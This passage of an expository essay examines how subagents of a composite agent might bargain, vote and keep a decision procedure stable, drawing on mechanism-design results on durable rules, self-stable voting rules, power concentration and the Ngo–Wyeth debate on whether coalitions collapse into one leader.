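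Nobody has yet proved that bargaining would lead to the combination Ngo describes. A proof would have to compare procedures for subagents with private information, and allow for the waste that can be needed to induce honesty, as in Myerson's example of the seller. Ngo presents the hypothesis as a direction for research and asks whether some types of incentive-compatible procedure make it especially easy for subagents to find a procedure close to the best bargain.

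## Whether the agreed procedure lasts

When subagents A and B agreed to divide the questions between them, each knew how much every question mattered to the other. If they have to ask each other, each can gain by lying. A party can't change Nash's solution by multiplying all its utilities by the same number, but it can by misreporting the ratios between them. Suppose A claims that the questions B cares about most are worth 6 to it instead of 1, and truthfully reports that its own top questions are worth 3. If both get 0 when they fail to agree, the solution gives A all its own top questions and a quarter of B's. A's true average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.625, and B's falls to 1.125.

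If B tells the same kind of lie, each appears to care most about the other's questions, so the solution swaps their domains. Each then decides only the questions it cares about least and gets 0.5, less than it would get from random dictatorship.

The subagents can prevent this if each names only the type of question it would rather control. If they name different types, each gets its choice. If they name the same type, they toss a coin for it, and the loser gets the other type. Telling the truth is then best whatever the other subagent names. If B names the other type, A gets 1.5 by telling the truth and 1 on average by lying. If B names A's favourite, A gets 1 on average by telling the truth and 0.5 by lying. But this rule can't distinguish a subagent that cares three times as much about one type as the other from one that barely has a preference.

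A subagent can also lie about its fallback. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) finds that there is always a mechanism that wastes nothing and leaves neither party worse off than its fallback. In the simplest case, both subagents know that neither could get more than 1.5 on its own, so they can adopt domains without asking about fallbacks.

### Rules that everyone would vote to replace

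Even an honest agreement may not survive once subagents learn more about their own situations. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmström and Myerson, 1983) shows that a group may unanimously reject a rule that was efficient among those that keep its members honest. In one such case, subagent A turns out to be either cautious or eager, and B either robust or fragile. All four combinations are equally likely, and each subagent learns only its own situation. The table shows what three options are worth to them.

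| Option | Cautious A | Eager A | Robust B | Fragile B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 9 | 0 | −8 |

Suppose the subagents agree in advance to take Y if B says it is fragile, and otherwise to take X if A says it is cautious and Z if A says it is eager. Honesty is an equilibrium. A robust B expects a payoff of 1 from telling the truth, since X and Z are equally likely, and the same from claiming to be fragile. Before learning their situations, A expects 4 and B expects 1, and no other incentive-compatible rule gives them a larger total. Both would prefer X to Y when A is cautious and B is fragile, but if they agreed to take X in that case, a robust B would claim to be fragile.

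Now suppose each subagent has learned its own situation, and someone proposes taking X for certain. If A is cautious, it would get 2 instead of the 1.5 it expects from the rule. B would get 2 instead of 1, whichever situation it is in. So whenever A is cautious, both vote to drop the rule.

An eager A votes against the proposal, and B learns from this that A is eager. A robust B then expects Z, which is worth nothing to it, so it claims to be fragile and gets Y. The eager A gets 4 instead of the 6.5 it could expect before the vote. Judged from the start, the chance to vote lowers A's expected payoff from 4 to 3 and raises B's from 1 to 1.5, so their total falls from 5 to 4.5.

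If A proposes X, B has good reason to believe that A is cautious, because only a cautious A gains from X. Dutta and Vohra (2001), in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core*, call a claim about one's situation credible if one would prefer the proposed change exactly when the claim is true.

In Holmström and Myerson's model, somebody may propose an alternative to the existing rule after the subagents learn their situations. The subagents then vote in secret, and the alternative passes only if the vote is unanimous. Holmström and Myerson call the existing rule durable if, for every possible alternative, this vote has an equilibrium in which the group keeps the rule. They prove that some rules are both efficient and durable.

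A durable rule is not necessarily a good one. Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, discusses another example by Holmström and Myerson, in which each of two members is equally likely to be either of two types. A safe option is always worth 2 to both. A joint option is worth 3 to both if their types match and 0 if they don't. The existing rule always takes the safe option. An alternative would ask both members for their types and take the joint option if their answers match, which is worth 2.5 on average if both are honest. But if each expects the other to answer at random, the alternative is worth only 1.75, so both vote to keep the existing rule. That makes the existing rule durable, even though both would be better off under the alternative if they answered honestly.

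Legros proposes a stricter test, strong durability, under which no equilibrium of any such vote may leave any type of member better off. He proves that some rules pass if, among other conditions, at least one member's utility does not depend on the others' private information. *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games* (Serrano and Vohra, 2005) applies a similarly strict test to coalitions that might break away from a larger group. In that setting, there may be no stable arrangement.

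*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) considers arguments that parties who agree on a mechanism before they receive private information can reach an incentive-efficient result, whereas agreeing afterwards may add restrictions. Subagents that choose a procedure for unforeseen decisions have the advantage of agreeing early, but they lose it if they can reopen the agreement whenever they like. One remedy is to let a change apply only to decisions about which nobody has private information yet. In the example, A would then vote against X, which is worth only 1 to it on average before it learns its situation, and B would learn nothing from A's vote.

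### The procedure for choosing the procedure

If subagents can vote on their procedure, they need a procedure for that vote. One way to stop the regress is to find a rule that a group would keep if it used that rule to vote on replacing it. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied such self-stable rules in 2004. In their model, a group decides whether to change the status quo, and a voting rule is the number of yes votes that a change needs. Members know roughly how often each of them will favour change, and use this to work out which rule would suit them best.

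In this example, five subagents have one vote each. Two are eager and favour every change. Three are cautious, and each independently favours a change with probability 0.2. The table shows how often each kind of subagent gets the outcome it favours.

| Yes votes needed | Cautious subagents | Eager subagents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

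Simple majority is not self-stable in this group, because all three cautious subagents would rather require four votes, and three votes are enough to make the change. Unanimity is not self-stable either, because all five subagents would rather require four votes. Requiring four votes is self-stable. It suits the cautious subagents best, since it amounts to a majority vote among the three of them, and the two eager subagents can't change it alone.

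Barberà and Jackson proved that for some groups no rule of this kind is self-stable. But a group can always find a stable arrangement if it may use one rule for ordinary decisions and another for changing that rule. The five subagents could keep simple majority for ordinary decisions by requiring four votes to amend it, because only three of them want the amendment. A demanding amendment rule protects good and bad procedures equally well.

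Semih Koray asked in 2000 whether a rule could always select itself from a list of rival rules, with members ranking the rules by the options they would pick. Plurality fails this test in the values example. It picks P from honest ballots, while a rule that elects the Condorcet winner picks the compromise K. If the subagents used plurality to choose between these two rules, B and C would outvote A by 60 to 40 and select the Condorcet rule. Koray proved that if a rule respects unanimity, treats all options alike and always selects itself, whatever the members' preferences and the rival rules, it is a dictatorship. A dictatorship selects itself because it always gives the dictator the option it wants.

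The regress does less harm if different rules lead to the same result at higher levels. Suppose the subagents in the values example vote honestly and can use plurality, the Condorcet rule or random dictatorship. Applied directly to the options, plurality gives P, the Condorcet rule gives K, and random dictatorship gives a lottery among P, Q and R. One level up, the subagents use each rule to choose among the three rules. A favours plurality, while B and C favour the Condorcet rule. Plurality and the Condorcet rule therefore both lead to K, and random dictatorship leads to P with probability 40% and to K with probability 60%. At the next level, only A votes for random dictatorship, so the probability that random dictatorship leads to P falls to 0.4 × 40% = 16%, and then to 6.4% at the level after that. Since all three rules lead to K or come ever closer to it, the subagents need not agree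 on where to stop.

This depends on which rules are on the list. If A's dictatorship were included, it would select itself at every level and keep choosing P. Takahiro Suzuki and Masahide Horita found that regresses of this kind usually converge when a large group chooses among a few standard voting rules, but a composite agent with only a few subagents can't rely on that result.

Majority votes on procedures can also cycle, as votes on options and vote trades can. *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* (Rubinstein, 1980) notes that a social system may then change continually. For example, if three subagents have equal votes, A and B might vote to share control without C. C can then offer B a larger share to exclude A instead, and A can respond by making C an offer. B may refuse C's offer if it foresees this, so foresight can preserve a procedure that the subagents would vote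 out if they considered only the next step.

### Replacing an inherited procedure

Foresight can also preserve a procedure that everyone would like to change. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin gave an example in 2012 about an absolute ruler who considers sharing power. In a version with two subagents, A decides everything at first, which is worth 2 to A and 1 to B. Limited power-sharing would be worth 3 to A and 2 to B, but it would also give B control over further changes. B would then take most of the power, leaving A with 1 and B with 3. A therefore refuses to share, even though both would gain from limited power-sharing, because B cannot promise to stop there.

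*The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) studies a group that inherits a procedure and, before each decision, may use it to choose a replacement. The group negotiates with an outsider whose minimum price is unknown. If that price is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, an offer of 0.4 always succeeds and an offer of 0.2 succeeds half the time. If nothing else mattered, members would prefer to offer 0.4 if they valued the agreement at more than 0.6, and 0.2 if they valued it at less.

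Members of a group become more willing to gamble on a tough offer, because the outsider's response reveals the lowest price it will accept. Once they know that price, all members want to offer exactly that much, so they no longer disagree. A member that might lose the next vote therefore gains from learning the price now. As a result, the group makes tougher offers than its members would make alone, and negotiations fail more often.

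Members that badly want an agreement can respond by giving up power. Suppose the group decides by simple majority, and two of its five members want a safe offer. A third would gamble under majority rule, but would make the safe offer if it were sure to make every later decision too. The first two can vote with the third to put it in charge. Anesi and Buisseret show that steps like this continue, sometimes over many periods, until one member has all the negotiating power. Only that member can then change the procedure.

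The model predicts dictatorship from any democratic starting point, but the reason for concentrating power in it applies only when dealing with an outsider whose limits are unknown. A and B have no such reason when they divide questions between themselves. A composite agent that spent most of its time negotiating with others would be at greater risk of dictatorship, but it could keep its internal decisions under a separate procedure that its negotiator could not change.

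### Why a loser would comply

A procedure needs enforcement even if nobody votes to replace it. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, reviews the economist Leonid Hurwicz's theory that institutions depend on enforcement in a larger game. In that game, people choose whether to obey the institution's rules and whether to punish those who don't. A composite agent may have no outside court, so each subagent must find it worthwhile to comply, or other subagents must find it worthwhile to force compliance.

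B's incentive to keep to a lottery depends on whether the draw is repeated. Under random dictatorship, with a new draw for each decision, B has a 40% chance of deciding and expects 0.8 per decision. It would expect the same before a single draw to choose a permanent ruler. But after losing that draw, B would have nothing more to gain from the group, whereas after losing one of many draws it can still expect 0.8 from each later decision.

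Suppose each subagent values a decision 90% as much as the one before, so all later decisions together are worth nine times their average payoff. B has just lost a question it cares about. It can comply, or it can defy the group by taking its own option and leaving, after which it gets 0.4 per decision. The table compares B's expected payoffs under four procedures. The question is worth 3 to B under every procedure except domains, where it belongs to A and is worth only 1 to B.

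| Procedure | B complies | B defies the group and leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One draw for good, won by A | 0 | 3 + 9 × 0.4 = 6.6 |
| Weighted majority | 0 | 6.6 |
| New draw for each decision | 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Domains | 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 | 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 |

B stays if there is a new draw for each decision, but only by a small margin. It would leave if it valued each decision only 80% as much as the one before, because complying would then be worth 3.2 and leaving 4.6. B has a much stronger incentive to stay under domains, because it expects more from later decisions and has less to gain by seizing A's questions.

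Repeated random dictatorship can also become permanent rule by one subagent if the subagents ever use a draw to choose their procedure, because the winner could choose its own dictatorship. A group that relies on repeated draws therefore has to exclude the choice of procedure from them.

### Would a coalition collapse into one leader?

In reply to Ngo's proposal that an agent could be a coalition of subagents, the researcher Cole Wyeth suggested that such an agent might make decisions by Nash bargaining among its parts. It would then not be an expected utility maximiser, since it might prefer tossing a coin to decide which subagent gets a cake to giving the cake to either one outright. But Wyeth thought this arrangement looked inherently unstable, because the subagents might pick a leader at random, and the agent would from then on maximise that leader's expected utility.

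Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is "very far from the Pareto frontier". Whether this is right depends on what the subagents want. If Alice and Bob both value every slice of cake equally, a coin toss for control gives each of them half a cake on average, and no other arrangement can give both of them more. Wyeth's collapse would therefore not reduce the amount either expects. A and B, however, both do better with domains than with a random leader, and A would agree to the leader only if running the domains reduced its payoff by more than 0.3 per decision. In the values example, all three subagents would prefer the compromise K to a random leader.

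Efficiency gives subagents a reason not to choose a leader voluntarily, but a subagent that has become strong enough to dismiss the others could still take over. Ngo conceded that coalitions are unstable in this way, since countries often fall into dictatorship. But he argued that coalitions have a "meta-stability" that dictatorships lack, because countries that become dictatorships tend to be overtaken by countries that don't. This argument depends on competition, so a composite agent with no competitors could stay under one inefficient leader indefinitely.

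Another participant in the discussion also doubted the historical claim. Democracies became dominant only from the eighteenth century, and the participant thought AI that can do most human work could make dictatorships viable again, because rulers would no longer depend on a productive population.

Ngo also gives a reason for coalitions that doesn't depend on competition between countries. Subagents may understand the world in different terms. One may devise a clever plan that another expects to fail because similar plans usually do, even if it can't find a specific flaw. An agent that forced all its parts to think like their leader would lose such warnings. Ngo expects this advantage to disappear only for agents that can plan in the real world as precisely as the chess program Stockfish plans in chess, which he thinks is well beyond what he would call superintelligence. Wyeth later became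 more doubtful that Bayesian reasoning is a complete theory of intelligence, but he remained unconvinced that coalitions are the right replacement.
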